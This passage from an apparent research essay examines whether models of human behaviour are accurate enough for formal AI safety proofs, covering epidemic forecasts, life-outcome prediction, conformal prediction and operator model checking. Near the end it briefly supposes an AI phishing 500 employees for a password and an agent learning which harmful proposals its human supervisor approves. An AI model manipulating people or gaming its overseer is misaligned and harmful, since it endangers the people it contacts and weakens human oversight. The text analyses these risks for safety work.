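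An ensemble that combined all the submitted forecasts had 39% less error than the benchmark for one to four weeks ahead. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of the outcomes, so outcomes fell outside them twice as often as they should have. Only three of the 28 models, including the ensemble, had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of the outcomes, and the lowest figure was 31%. One model from the University of Southern California had 25% less error than the benchmark, but its 95% intervals contained only 52% of the outcomes.

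Errors in forecasts of deaths were about 76% larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Two teams also forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their errors were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. For most models, the share of outcomes that fell within the prediction intervals changed little between one and four weeks, and at longer horizons it was stable or fell. Deaths are relatively easy to forecast because they follow infections with a delay.

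As with the Bank of England's inflation forecasts, the misses were concentrated in the periods when accuracy mattered most. The models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of the outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide.

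Forecasts a few weeks ahead may not need a theory of behavior to be well calibrated. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* reports that when its statistical method forecast past COVID-19 data up to four weeks ahead, its prediction intervals contained the outcome about as often as they were meant to. Intervals of 80% and above, which a safety proof would use, contained it slightly too rarely.

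### When people react to the epidemic

Only seven of the 28 models explicitly assumed that social distancing or other behavior would change during the forecast period. *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* finds that only one model for forecasting deaths explicitly assumed that policy would change as the pandemic got worse.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 people catch a virus this week, and each of them infects two others next week. If nobody becomes immune or changes their behavior, 1,024,000 people will catch it in the tenth week from now. Now suppose people see fewer friends as infections rise, so that each infected person infects only

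2/(1 + I/10,000)

others, where I is the number of infections that week. Infections then level off at 10,000 a week, because at that level each person infects exactly one other.

After one week, the two models differ by 9%, with 2,000 infections in the first and 1,818 in the second. If people react half as strongly, the 10,000 in the formula becomes 20,000. Infections then level off at 20,000, but the figure after one week is 1,905. These cases are hard to tell apart using early data. *Network Behavioral-Feedback SIR Epidemic Model* (2025) cites analytical work that also finds that people's reactions lower the peak of an epidemic and that ignoring them leads to forecast errors.

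*Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* reports that forecasts made in July 2020 had a median error of 1.8% at one week and 24.6% at 12 weeks. Imperial's international projections had an error of 98.8% at 12 weeks. Models based on transmission tended to predict too many infections. The paper suggests this was because people and governments respond to rising cases, so exponential growth rarely lasts.

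People may also react to the forecast itself, which *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* calls forecast feedback. The Forecast Hub asked teams to account for every possible change in behavior and policy, but most teams' forecasts depended on specific assumptions about both. When such a forecast fails, it can be hard to tell whether the model was wrong or people heeded the warning.

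Epidemic models that include people's reactions have done better at long range. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) compared models of US deaths and found that those representing both transmission and people's responses tended to give better long-term forecasts. This is a correlation, and the better teams may have differed in other ways. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by fitting the same kind of model to past data with and without behavioral feedback. For Texas, including feedback reduced the error by a third at 60 days and by half at 90 days. In another 60-day comparison, the two versions were about equally accurate.

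*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) uses a language model to generate people's reactions instead, and tests it on autumn 2020. The model's training data may include accounts of that autumn, so the test could overstate how well it would forecast a new epidemic.

### Mechanisms, policies and bounds

Simulations are most convincing when used to explore mechanisms. The ring of houses proves that mild preferences can produce full segregation, though not that they did so in any real city. According to *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), researchers used a version of the Austrian model to explain Canada's inflation after the pandemic as the result of input costs at first, then expectations, and finally demand from other firms. Engineers can similarly use simulations to look for failures. If a price-setting AI system causes a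 chain of bankruptcies in one run, they have a specific danger to investigate, even if they don't trust the model's forecasts.

The evidence also supports some comparisons between policies. If a model predicts 10,000 deaths with schools closed and 15,000 with schools open, and both numbers are half the true figures, closing the schools still saves lives. But if parents respond to closed schools by letting their children meet at home, and the model leaves this out, the error affects only the forecast for closed schools and can reverse the ranking. A model also has to represent the policies it compares. *SL-BiLEM* (2026) notes that purely data-driven methods can forecast well but cannot compare policies that were never tried.

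*Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* describes how researchers at Cornell University ran their simulation with 2,000 combinations of plausible values for parameters that nobody had yet measured among students. According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, the US Scenario Modeling Hub asks several teams to project the same scenarios, such as high or low vaccination, over three to 24 months. Both methods help officials avoid a choice that works only under one set of assumptions. A proof that one policy is better would have to show that it is better under every possible set of assumptions, including those that nobody simulated.

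Simulations provide much weaker support for bounds on what can happen. An engineer can easily run the 3,000 trials without a failure that support a failure rate below 0.1%. But that rate applies to the simulation, and more runs do not show how far the simulation is from reality. Even with 3,000 runs per scenario, CovidSim did not describe British deaths well.

An engineer could instead derive a bound that does not depend on how people react. In the invented epidemic, if an infected person never infects more than two others, at most 1,024,000 infections can occur in the tenth week. With the stronger reaction, the actual number is about 9,900, so a hospital that planned for the bound would prepare for about 100 times too many patients. Even that bound fails if a holiday or a more contagious variant raises that maximum from two to three.

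## Can machine learning predict what people will do?

The models of economies and epidemics start from assumptions about how people behave. Machine learning can instead find patterns in the records of many people's lives and use those patterns to predict what one person will do. If this worked well enough, an engineer could build the human part of a world model from data, without a theory of behavior.

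### 160 teams and six outcomes

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) created and describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used data from a study that has followed thousands of American children born in large cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Each team received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age 9. The teams also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the other half: the child's grades and persistence, the household's material hardship, whether it had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

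In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, and many used machine learning. The organizers scored them by R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of a forecaster who predicts the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model)/(squared error of the average).

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model no better than predicting the average has an R² of 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is still √0.8, or 89%, of what it was without the model. An engineer using the best prediction of a child's grades could therefore narrow the interval around it by only about 11%. With an R² of 0.05, the interval would be only 2.5% narrower.

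A simple regression with only four variables predicted almost as well as the winning models. The variables were the mother's race, marital status and education at the child's birth, and a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, at age 9. Combining the teams' predictions did not help much, because the predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

The errors were largest for families far from the average, which are often the ones a safety specification is about. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025), about 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. A model that predicts "no eviction" for all of them is right about 94% of the time but misses every eviction.

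### Why the predictions failed

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the algorithms had missed. They chose many children whose grades, on a scale from 1 to 4, were much higher or lower than the winning model had predicted.

| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the data missed |
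|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He spent that term studying online in the basement, where he played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbor got her ready for school, and her grandparents and an aunt supported the family |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | The survey's lowest option for closeness to her mother was "not very close", but they fought physically |

Charles moved to the basement after age 9, so no survey up to that age could have recorded the move. A survey could have covered Lola's neighbor. The survey did cover Hennessey's mother, but not in enough detail.

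Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error into two parts. Irreducible error is how much people with the same recorded variables still differ. Learning error is how far the model's prediction is from the true average for those people. Adding variables reduces the first part but can increase the second, because the model has more to learn from the same number of families. A model with only 1,000 variables and their pairwise interactions has 500,500 parameters to estimate, and the teams had 2,121 families to train on.

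Irreducible error does not by itself rule out a safety proof. Nobody can predict how a fair coin will land, but the probability of 1/2 is exactly right and a verifier can use it. Similarly, a world model could correctly give each family in some group a 6% chance of eviction. That might support a guarantee about the number of evictions in a city, though it would be little help in predicting what happens to any one family. Learning error is more dangerous for a proof because the probabilities themselves are wrong.

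Lundberg and colleagues expect low predictability to be normal for surveys of this kind. They suggest exceptions for predictions over very short periods, such as a day, and for outcomes that an earlier measurement of the same thing predicts well. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried up to 15,160 models on each of 484 outcomes from the same study and found support for the second exception. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. But R² reached 0.63 for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income.

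Complicated models contributed little to these successes. For the median outcome, a regression on the single best variable had an R² within 0.01 of the selected model's. The gap was 0.29 for height, but it disappeared when the researchers added one more variable to the regression, the child's height percentile at age 9. Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only half of the sample, with standard methods. They leave open whether newer methods would do better.

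### Forecasts of a whole society

Individual surprises should partly cancel out in a large group, so trends across a country might be easier to predict than one child's grades. For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) asked social scientists to forecast 12 monthly measures for the United States, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams received about three years of data and forecast the 12 months from May 2020. Six months later, 120 teams joined a second round with newer data.

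The organizers compared the scientists' forecasts with three simple methods: the historical average, a random walk and a straight trend line. The scientists were significantly more accurate than all three in only one of the 12 domains in the first round, and in five in the second. On average, they were no more accurate than 802 members of the public. For polarization in the second round, the scientists' errors were about twice those of the trend line.

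The pandemic made that year unusually hard to forecast, but a safety proof has to hold in unusual years too. The scientists did better when they knew the subject, used simpler models and relied on past data. Only one of the top teams from the first round was among the winners of the second, which suggests that a good forecaster is hard to identify from a track record.

### Lives written as sentences

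More data might reduce both kinds of error. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, used Danish government registers covering about six million people. They wrote each life as a series of artificial sentences about jobs, income, moves and diagnoses, and trained a model called life2vec on these sentences. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots.

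Life2vec used records from 2008 to 2015 to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the next four years. It scored 0.41 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, 11% better than the other methods tested. Dying is mostly not a decision, so this result reveals more about health than about behavior. Life2vec also predicted how people had answered four personality questions. It did better than an older type of neural network on all four, though the difference was statistically significant for only two.

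*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) needed far fewer people because it started with a language model that had already learned from text how education, jobs and illnesses are related. The researchers trained the model further on data from about 65,000 participants in a German survey. Given someone's life up to a random point, it correctly predicted the type of the next recorded event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a standard method called XGBoost. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for XGBoost.

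So the main advance is in timing. Some of the events are also easy to predict, such as the end of military service after its start. When the next event was the person's death, LifeSentence predicted it in only 29.8% of cases, compared with 10.3% for XGBoost. The errors grow over longer periods. The model's predictions of when a particular kind of event would happen were off by 4.2 years on average.

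These results are hard to compare with those of the Fragile Families Challenge, because the predicted outcomes and the scores used differ. Both models were also tested on people from the same registers or survey that supplied their training data, so the results show little about how well either model would work in another country or after a major reform. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025), which used essays by British people born in 1958, likewise warns that its results may not apply to today's pupils.

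### Language models in place of people

Other researchers ask a language model to answer as a particular person would. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues gave a model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The simulations matched people's answers to a large social survey about 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the simulations did 85% as well as the people themselves.

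In a harder test in 2025, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Toubia and colleagues built simulated copies of survey participants from their earlier answers, then compared the copies' answers with the participants' own in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the two sets of answers was only about 0.2. The copies' answers also varied less than the participants' did. This is a serious defect for a verifier, because a model with too little variation leaves out some of the unusual behavior that a proof has to cover.

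In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a language model, Centaur, to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The training data contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They scored Centaur by the probability it assigned to the choices of people left out of the training, and it did better than specialized psychological models in almost every experiment. It also predicted choices well after some changes to the experiments, such as a new cover story for the same task.

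Critics tested Centaur on tasks less like its training data. In a short-term memory test, it could recall 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. A model that accurately predicts people's choices in 160 experiments can therefore be badly wrong about people in a new one.

Language models do better at predicting average results. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to predict the effects in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and 0.90 for unpublished experiments that it could not have seen in training. For comparison, in a different behavioral study described in *Can large language models help predict results* (2024), the average correlation was 0.61 for forecasts by researchers and 0.38 for initial forecasts by people recruited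 at a university. However, correlation does not measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. A model that predicted every effect to be twice its true size would still have a perfect correlation, and GPT-4 did tend to overestimate the effects.

Forecasting tournaments are a cleaner test, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the best language model scored 0.101 and a group of exceptionally accurate human forecasters scored 0.081. The institute extrapolated that models would catch up around the end of 2026. They may well, but a proof requires much more than matching the best human forecasters, who are often wrong.

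### From accuracy to a guarantee

Conformal prediction can give any predictor a statistical guarantee, even a predictor that nobody understands. Suppose an engineer has 99 past cases that the model did not train on, and ranks the model's errors on them from smallest to largest. The error in the next case will be no larger than the 90th error with probability at least 90%. A 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 such cases.

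The guarantee is less useful when the model predicts poorly. For grades in the Fragile Families data, the interval would be valid but hardly narrower than one based on the average alone. The 90% is also an average over everyone. If 6% of families go through an eviction, the method could be wrong about every one of them and still be right 90% of the time overall.

The method also assumes that the next case comes from the same population and circumstances as the earlier ones. More exactly, the cases must be equally likely to have come in any order. A system that acts on its predictions can break this assumption. For example, refusing loans to people it expects to default can change who applies. The proof then fails for the same reason as one built on a measured error rate e.

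### Does a dangerous planner prove that good models exist?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that good enough world models are possible. This argument does not depend on the forecasting record.

The argument is strongest for plans that depend on many particular people. Suppose a plan works only if 20 people each do what the AI expects. If the AI predicts each person correctly 90% of the time, independently, the plan succeeds 12% of the time. A 90% chance of success requires 99.5% accuracy on each person. An AI that regularly succeeded at such plans would have to understand those people very well, at least in the situations it put them in.

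But a planner can often choose a plan that needs much less. Suppose an AI wants one employee at a large company to reveal a password, and it writes to 500 of them. If each has an independent 1% chance of giving in, the probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%.

The plan is highly reliable even though the AI can't predict who will fall for it. If a verifier has to prove that no employee will reveal a password, that claim has a 0.7% chance of being true under the same model of people. A planner can also watch what happens and try something else, as a strong chess player does against a beginner whose moves are unpredictable.

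The verifier, like the planner, can be selective. It does not have to predict the effects of every action, because it can reject any action whose effects are too uncertain. This narrows the gap between them, but the planner needs to predict only whether its plan reaches one goal, while the verifier has to bound every harmful effect of each action it accepts, including effects on people the plan does not take into account. An AI planning how to raise a company's sales can ignore what its advertisements do to people who buy nothing, but a proof that the advertisements harm nobody has to cover those people as well.

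Even if an AI has an excellent model of people, engineers may be unable to use it in a proof, because it may be as opaque as LifeSentence, which has 24 billion parameters. If engineers used such a network to check another AI, both would be opaque, and the proof about that AI would depend on test results for the network. The argument from dangerous plans supports the claim that an accurate model of some human behavior could exist, but not that anyone could establish the model's error bound or check how it works.

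## How are human operators modeled when machines are verified?

A trained operator at a control panel is much easier to model than a family's life over the next six years, because the operator has a written procedure, a screen and a handful of buttons. Researchers have included such operators in formal proofs since the 1990s. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review this work in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*. This research arose because it is hard to anticipate how people and automation can fail together when neither would fail alone.

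The usual technique is model checking. The analyst describes each part of the system as a state machine, which is a list of the part's possible states and the events that move it from one to another. Separate machines describe the device's internal workings, its screen and buttons, the operator's task and, if needed, the surroundings. A software tool then runs the machines together and searches every combination of states they can reach. If the four machines have 10, 5, 8 and 2 states, there are at most 800 combinations. Real systems have millions, and the number of combinations is the main limit on the method.

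The simplest model of the operator allows any button press at any time. A proof that succeeds with this fully nondeterministic model covers every possible sequence of presses, but such a proof is often impossible. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012) point out in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* that a pilot can always crash the plane, so no aircraft would pass verification.

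Other researchers model the operator's goals, beliefs and attention. These cognitive models can explain why an error happens, but they miss any error whose cause the analyst left out. A task model is a compromise that describes the steps the operator should take and when. The analyst can then add errors to it.

### A pump that delivers pain medication

In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, Bolton and Bass apply the method to a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves a painkiller. A practitioner first programs three values from the prescription: the size of a dose, the minimum delay between doses and the most the patient may receive in an hour. The pump has a small screen and eight buttons.

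They wrote the task model in a language called the Enhanced Operator Function Model. It breaks each activity into smaller ones, down to single button presses, and attaches conditions that determine when an activity may start, when it repeats and when it is complete. For each of the three values, the task goes roughly like this:

1. When the screen asks for the value, start changing it.
2. Repeat until the displayed value matches the prescription.
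3. Press "enter", which brings up the next screen.

Bolton and Bass kept the model small by reducing every number to "correct" or "incorrect". They set out to prove that whenever the pump delivers medication, all three values match the prescription. They also checked that this property was not trivially true, since a pump that never delivered anything would satisfy it.

The property held when the practitioner followed the procedure. Bolton and Bass then added errors based on the psychologist James Reason's account of slips, in which people who know the right procedure fail to pay attention. A slip can make someone leave out an activity, repeat it or do an inappropriate one. In the model, an activity can therefore start, stop or repeat when its conditions for doing so aren't met. A counter limits the total number of slips.

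A single slip was enough to violate the property. The practitioner enters the dose correctly but presses "enter" at the delay prompt without changing the displayed value. They then set the hourly limit correctly and start the treatment, and the pump runs with the wrong delay.

Bolton and Bass tried two remedies. The first changes the pump so that it will not start until the practitioner has reviewed the prescription. The second, for hospitals that cannot modify the pump, changes the procedure so that practitioners always review the prescription before starting the pump. The table shows what the model checker found.

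| Version | Slips allowed | Property | States visited (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pump and procedure | 0 | Holds | 4.1 |
| Original pump and procedure | 1 | Fails | 1.6 |
| Pump requires a review | 1 | Holds | 43.0 |
| Procedure requires a review | 1 | Holds | 44.5 |
| Pump requires a review | 2 | Fails | 85.9 |
| Procedure requires a review | 2 | Fails | 5.5 |

(The search stops at the first failure, so the state counts for failures are not comparable with the others.)

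Both remedies work if the practitioner makes only one slip, but two slips can defeat them. If the pump requires a review, the practitioner can forget to correct the delay while programming and again while reviewing. If only the procedure requires it, the practitioner can forget to correct the delay and then start the treatment without a review. Bolton and Bass say it isn't clear how to prevent such failures by changing the pump or the training.

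The last two rows also depend on Bolton and Bass's judgment that a particular slip was unlikely. In the first failures the tool found with two slips, a practitioner mistook the screen that sets the delay for the screen that starts treatment. They removed that slip from the model by hand and ran the search again. This is a sensible way to look for more plausible failures, but if the property had then held, the proof would have applied only to practitioners who never make that mistake.

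The model also leaves out errors by practitioners who have learned the wrong procedure, because it covers only slips, which are mistakes made by people who know what to do. The simulated practitioner also cannot abandon a task and start over, as real people do when a machine doesn't work as they expect.

### How the number of errors is limited

An earlier method by Bolton and colleagues works at the level of single button presses. It uses a classification by Erik Hollnagel, who sorted errors by what an observer would see instead of by their cause. A person can omit an action, repeat it, jump ahead to a later one, go back to an earlier one or do something not in the plan. Hollnagel also lists errors of timing, such as starting too early, but the method doesn't cover these because its models have no clock.

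More complicated errors are combinations of these simple ones. For example, swapping two neighboring steps takes a skip and a jump back, so it counts as two errors. A proof that allows only one error does not cover an operator who makes this swap.

A proof that allows for more operator errors is more valuable but harder to get. In a hypothetical 20-step procedure where the operator can skip the action at each step or press one of eight wrong buttons instead, there are 180 ways to make exactly one error, 15,390 ways to make two and 831,060 ways to make three. Many of these sequences lead to the same state, so a model checker doesn't have to follow each one separately, but it can't avoid the growth altogether.

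In Bolton and colleagues' tests, the number of states grew exponentially with the number of errors allowed, and grew faster when the operator had more buttons. With 16 possible actions and up to eight errors, the analysis ran out of memory on a computer with 16 gigabytes, although the correct task had only two steps. The later method used for the pump scales much better. The number of states grew only linearly in its tests, with limits of up to 16 slips, because the method considers fewer kinds of error. A slip must affect a whole activity and does not change the order that the task prescribes.

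Allowing the modeled operator even one error can reveal a serious problem. Bolton and colleagues modeled a radiation therapy machine loosely based on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. Its X-ray mode uses a beam about 100 times as strong as its electron mode, and a metal spreader has to be in place to weaken it. In the model, the beam stays at X-ray strength for a dangerous moment after the operator switches to electron mode. Bolton and colleagues checked that the machine never fires at X-ray strength without the spreader. This held for an operator who made no errors, and the tool checked 1,648 states in less than a second. With one error allowed, the tool found a violation after 44 seconds.

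### When the operator has the wrong picture of the machine

An operator can also follow the procedure perfectly and still do the wrong thing because the machine is not in the mode they think it is in. Researchers call this mode confusion. To search for it, an analyst writes one state machine for the operator's mental model (what the operator believes the device is doing) and runs it alongside another for the device itself.

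Suppose a heater has two modes, on and off, and one button that switches between them. A timer also turns the heater off after an hour, but the operator doesn't know this. Four events are enough to cause trouble:

| Event | Heater | Operator believes it is |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Off | Off |
| Operator presses the button | On | On |
| Timer runs out | Off | On |
| Operator presses the button | On | Off |

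The operator presses the button the last time to turn the heater off before going home, and turns it on.

Separate "on" and "off" buttons solve the problem, and the proof is short because there are so few states. After pressing "on", the operator correctly believes that the heater is on, and after pressing "off", that it is off. The timer can only turn the heater off, so the operator may believe that the heater is on when it is off, but never the reverse. This assumes that the operator remembers which button they pressed last. If they can forget, the dangerous combination is possible again, and the heater needs a light that the operator checks before leaving.

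*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applies this method to an incident from a NASA study in which a crew flying a simulated MD-88 had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed altitude capture, a function that makes the autopilot level off at the set altitude. As the plane got close, the autopilot switched to a special mode for leveling off and disarmed altitude capture, which was no longer needed. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This canceled the leveling-off mode, and because altitude capture was already disarmed, the autopilot kept climbing. The captain noticed at 5,000 feet, and the plane leveled off at about 5,500.

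Rushby assumed that a pilot expects capture to stay armed until the plane reaches the chosen altitude, unless the pilot turns it off. When he compared this expectation with a simple model of the autopilot, the tool found the incident in a quarter of a second. He then tried a repair that other researchers had proposed after studying the same autopilot by hand. The tool found that the repair introduced a new surprise, because telling the autopilot to hold its current altitude would now disarm capture. After he corrected that, the tool found that pressing the capture button a second time did not always cancel the capture. The autopilot and the mental model agreed in all seven reachable states only after a third change.

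He also modeled a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief about capture flip at any moment. The tool found many failures, which disappeared when he added a light showing whether capture was armed and had the pilot look at it before every action. This replaces an assumption about memory with one about attention, which is better because designers can make a light hard to miss.

An indicator light helps only if it shows what the operator needs to know. Rushby cites Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann's analysis of an autopilot in service whose pilots could not accurately predict what certain actions would do. If two states of a machine look the same on the display but respond differently to the same button, even a well-trained operator who relies on the display cannot tell what the button will do.

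Rushby did not know whether his model matched the real autopilot, and nobody can inspect a pilot's mental model directly. He used plausible expectations, such as those a training manual would create, because he was looking for possible surprises, not trying to prove that there were none. A crude mental model is useful for this purpose if it reveals one real surprise, but a proof of safety would need a model that covered every belief a pilot might hold.

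### How likely is an error?

A proof that a system tolerates one operator error does not establish how often operators make two. Engineers in the nuclear industry developed human reliability analysis to estimate the probability of human error. One of the best-known methods, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), dates from a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It breaks a task into steps, takes an error probability for each step from tables and combines them. A simpler method called SPAR-H starts with a probability of 0.01 for errors of diagnosis and 0.001 for errors of action, then multiplies by factors for conditions such as stress and lack of time. If an operator has barely enough time (a factor of 10) and is under high stress (a factor of 2), the estimated probability of an error of action rises from 0.001 to 0.02, or one in 50 attempts.

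These methods can estimate how many errors the pump's review step prevents. Suppose a hospital programs 10,000 prescriptions a year, and a practitioner forgets to set the delay with probability 0.001. Without a review, about 10 patients a year get the wrong delay. If the practitioner is equally likely to forget it again during the review, and the two errors are independent, the expected number falls to one patient every 100 years.

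But the same tired person is doing both, and THERP has a correction for this. When the second error depends highly on the first, its probability after the first becomes

(1 + p)/2,

where p is what the probability would be if the errors were independent. For p = 0.001 this is about 0.5, so the review catches only half the errors and five patients a year still get the wrong delay. The benefit of the review therefore varies by a factor of 500, depending on an assumption that a proof for one slip never has to mention.

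The International HRA Empirical Study tested human reliability methods by having teams of analysts predict how 14 crews of licensed operators would handle emergencies in a Norwegian reactor simulator. The predictions varied considerably between methods, and sometimes between teams that used the same method, so the number a verifier would receive depends partly on who produces it.

Even a perfect match with the simulator would support only weak claims about rare errors. If none of 14 crews fails at a task, analysts can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 19%, assuming the crews are independent and behave in the simulator as they would in a real emergency. They can collect more data on routine actions, but the emergencies that matter most are rare and differ from each other.

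Bolton, Zheng and Kang, in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, add error probabilities to the model checking of human tasks. An analyst can then estimate how likely a failure is, as well as check whether it can happen. The estimate is only as reliable as the probabilities the analyst enters.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when a safety assessment relies on an untested assumption about operators. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which lowers the plane's nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. It activated if just one of the two sensors measuring the nose's angle to the oncoming air gave a high reading.

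*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how Boeing assessed the hazard of MCAS acting when it shouldn't. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize the problem and could counteract it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and would follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes switching off its electric motor. Boeing used these assumptions for all its aircraft models, and they were consistent with Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance. On this basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

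Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the test only moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have. It didn't simulate a faulty sensor, which also has other effects. In the real flights, the captain's control column shook from takeoff on to warn of a stall, and alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The crews had to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

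Three crews faced this situation, and each responded differently:

| Flight | Response to the nose-down movements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Countered several, switched off the motor, switched it on again and then off for the rest of the flight | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered more than 20, but the last few only partly | Crashed, killing 189 |
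| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Countered two, at least partly, then switched off the motor, which was apparently on again shortly before the crash | Crashed, killing 157 |

The NTSB found that none of these responses matched Boeing's assumptions. Even the crew that landed safely did not switch off the motor at the first movement. The NTSB also concluded that the assessment did not adequately account for how several alerts at once would affect pilots.

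A formal model could have contained the same mistake as Boeing's assessment, which was not a model-checking proof. If pilots in the task model always perform the runaway stabilizer procedure as soon as the stabilizer moves by itself, the plane passes verification. If they can omit the procedure, the plane probably fails, but so would many others, because every airliner depends on its pilots doing some things right. An engineer would still have to decide which omissions are likely enough to design for.

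Formal modeling would have helped more with the description of the cockpit. Boeing tested how pilots responded when the stabilizer moved on its own and everything else was normal. A combined model that started from a faulty sensor would have included the sensor's effects on the alerts as well as on MCAS, and a search of that model would have shown that pilots would not face the situation Boeing tested. The analyst could then have tested the right situation in the simulator. This approach requires a complete account of what the machine shows pilots, but not a theory of how they think.

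The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Manufacturers should reconsider any assessment that assumes pilots will respond immediately and correctly to a failure, both for the 737 MAX and for all other airliners certified in the United States. They should take into account every alert that might accompany the failure, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The FAA should inform regulators abroad, and develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots and then write them into its rules. It should also set standards for systems that help pilots see which failure to deal with first, and require airliners to have them.

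A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that no method was available to evaluate the probability of human error in operating a particular design. By 2019 the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed, but was concerned that certification still did not require them.

### Trained people, written procedures, few controls

Task models work because the setting has already removed much of the difficulty of modeling people. The pump has eight buttons, so the list of everything a practitioner can do to it at any moment is short. The manual specifies which button is right. Training and licensing make operators more alike, and most operators want the machine to work, unlike Scriven's avoider, who wants to prove the predictor wrong. Designers can also change the situation when a proof fails, for example by blocking a button until the operator has done something else.

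People can still adapt to such changes, as the Lucas critique would suggest. A practitioner who knows that a review is coming may take less care when first entering the values. The proof for one slip stays valid, because it allows that slip wherever it occurs and does not depend on its probability. However, the proof does not cover an operator who makes two slips, which may become more common.

An operator who supervises an AI system may have even fewer controls than the practitioner with the pump. Suppose an AI agent proposes actions on a company's computers, and a person approves or rejects each one. In the task model, the person reads the proposal, rejects it if it is harmful and otherwise approves it. Whether the proposal is harmful is the model's most important condition, but no display shows it. The supervisor has to predict what the action would do and can't just compare two numbers,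 as the practitioner can with the pump and the prescription.

A limit on the number of errors also means less when there are many decisions. If an agent makes 300 harmful proposals over a year and the supervisor misses 1% of them, the probability that at least one gets through is about 95%, assuming independent errors. The probability is higher if the agent learns which kinds of proposal the supervisor tends to approve. A verifier can prove that the software never carries out an action without approval, just as it can prove that the modified pump never starts without a review, but the practitioner could complete that review and still miss the wrong delay.

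## Can people's movements be bounded instead of predicted?

Task models work because a control panel leaves an operator only a few things to do. A pedestrian has far more options, but nobody can move 50 meters in the next second. Engineers can calculate the area a person could reach in a given time, even if they don't know where the person wants to go, and then prove that a robot or a car stays clear of it.

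A reachable set contains every position that a person or vehicle could be in at a given moment, based on where they are now and stated limits on their speed and acceleration. If a car's planned path avoids everyone's reachable set at every moment, no collision is possible as long as everyone keeps to those limits. The proof is the same whether a pedestrian is running for a bus, looking at a phone or deliberately obstructing the car.

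### Three seconds of a pedestrian's future

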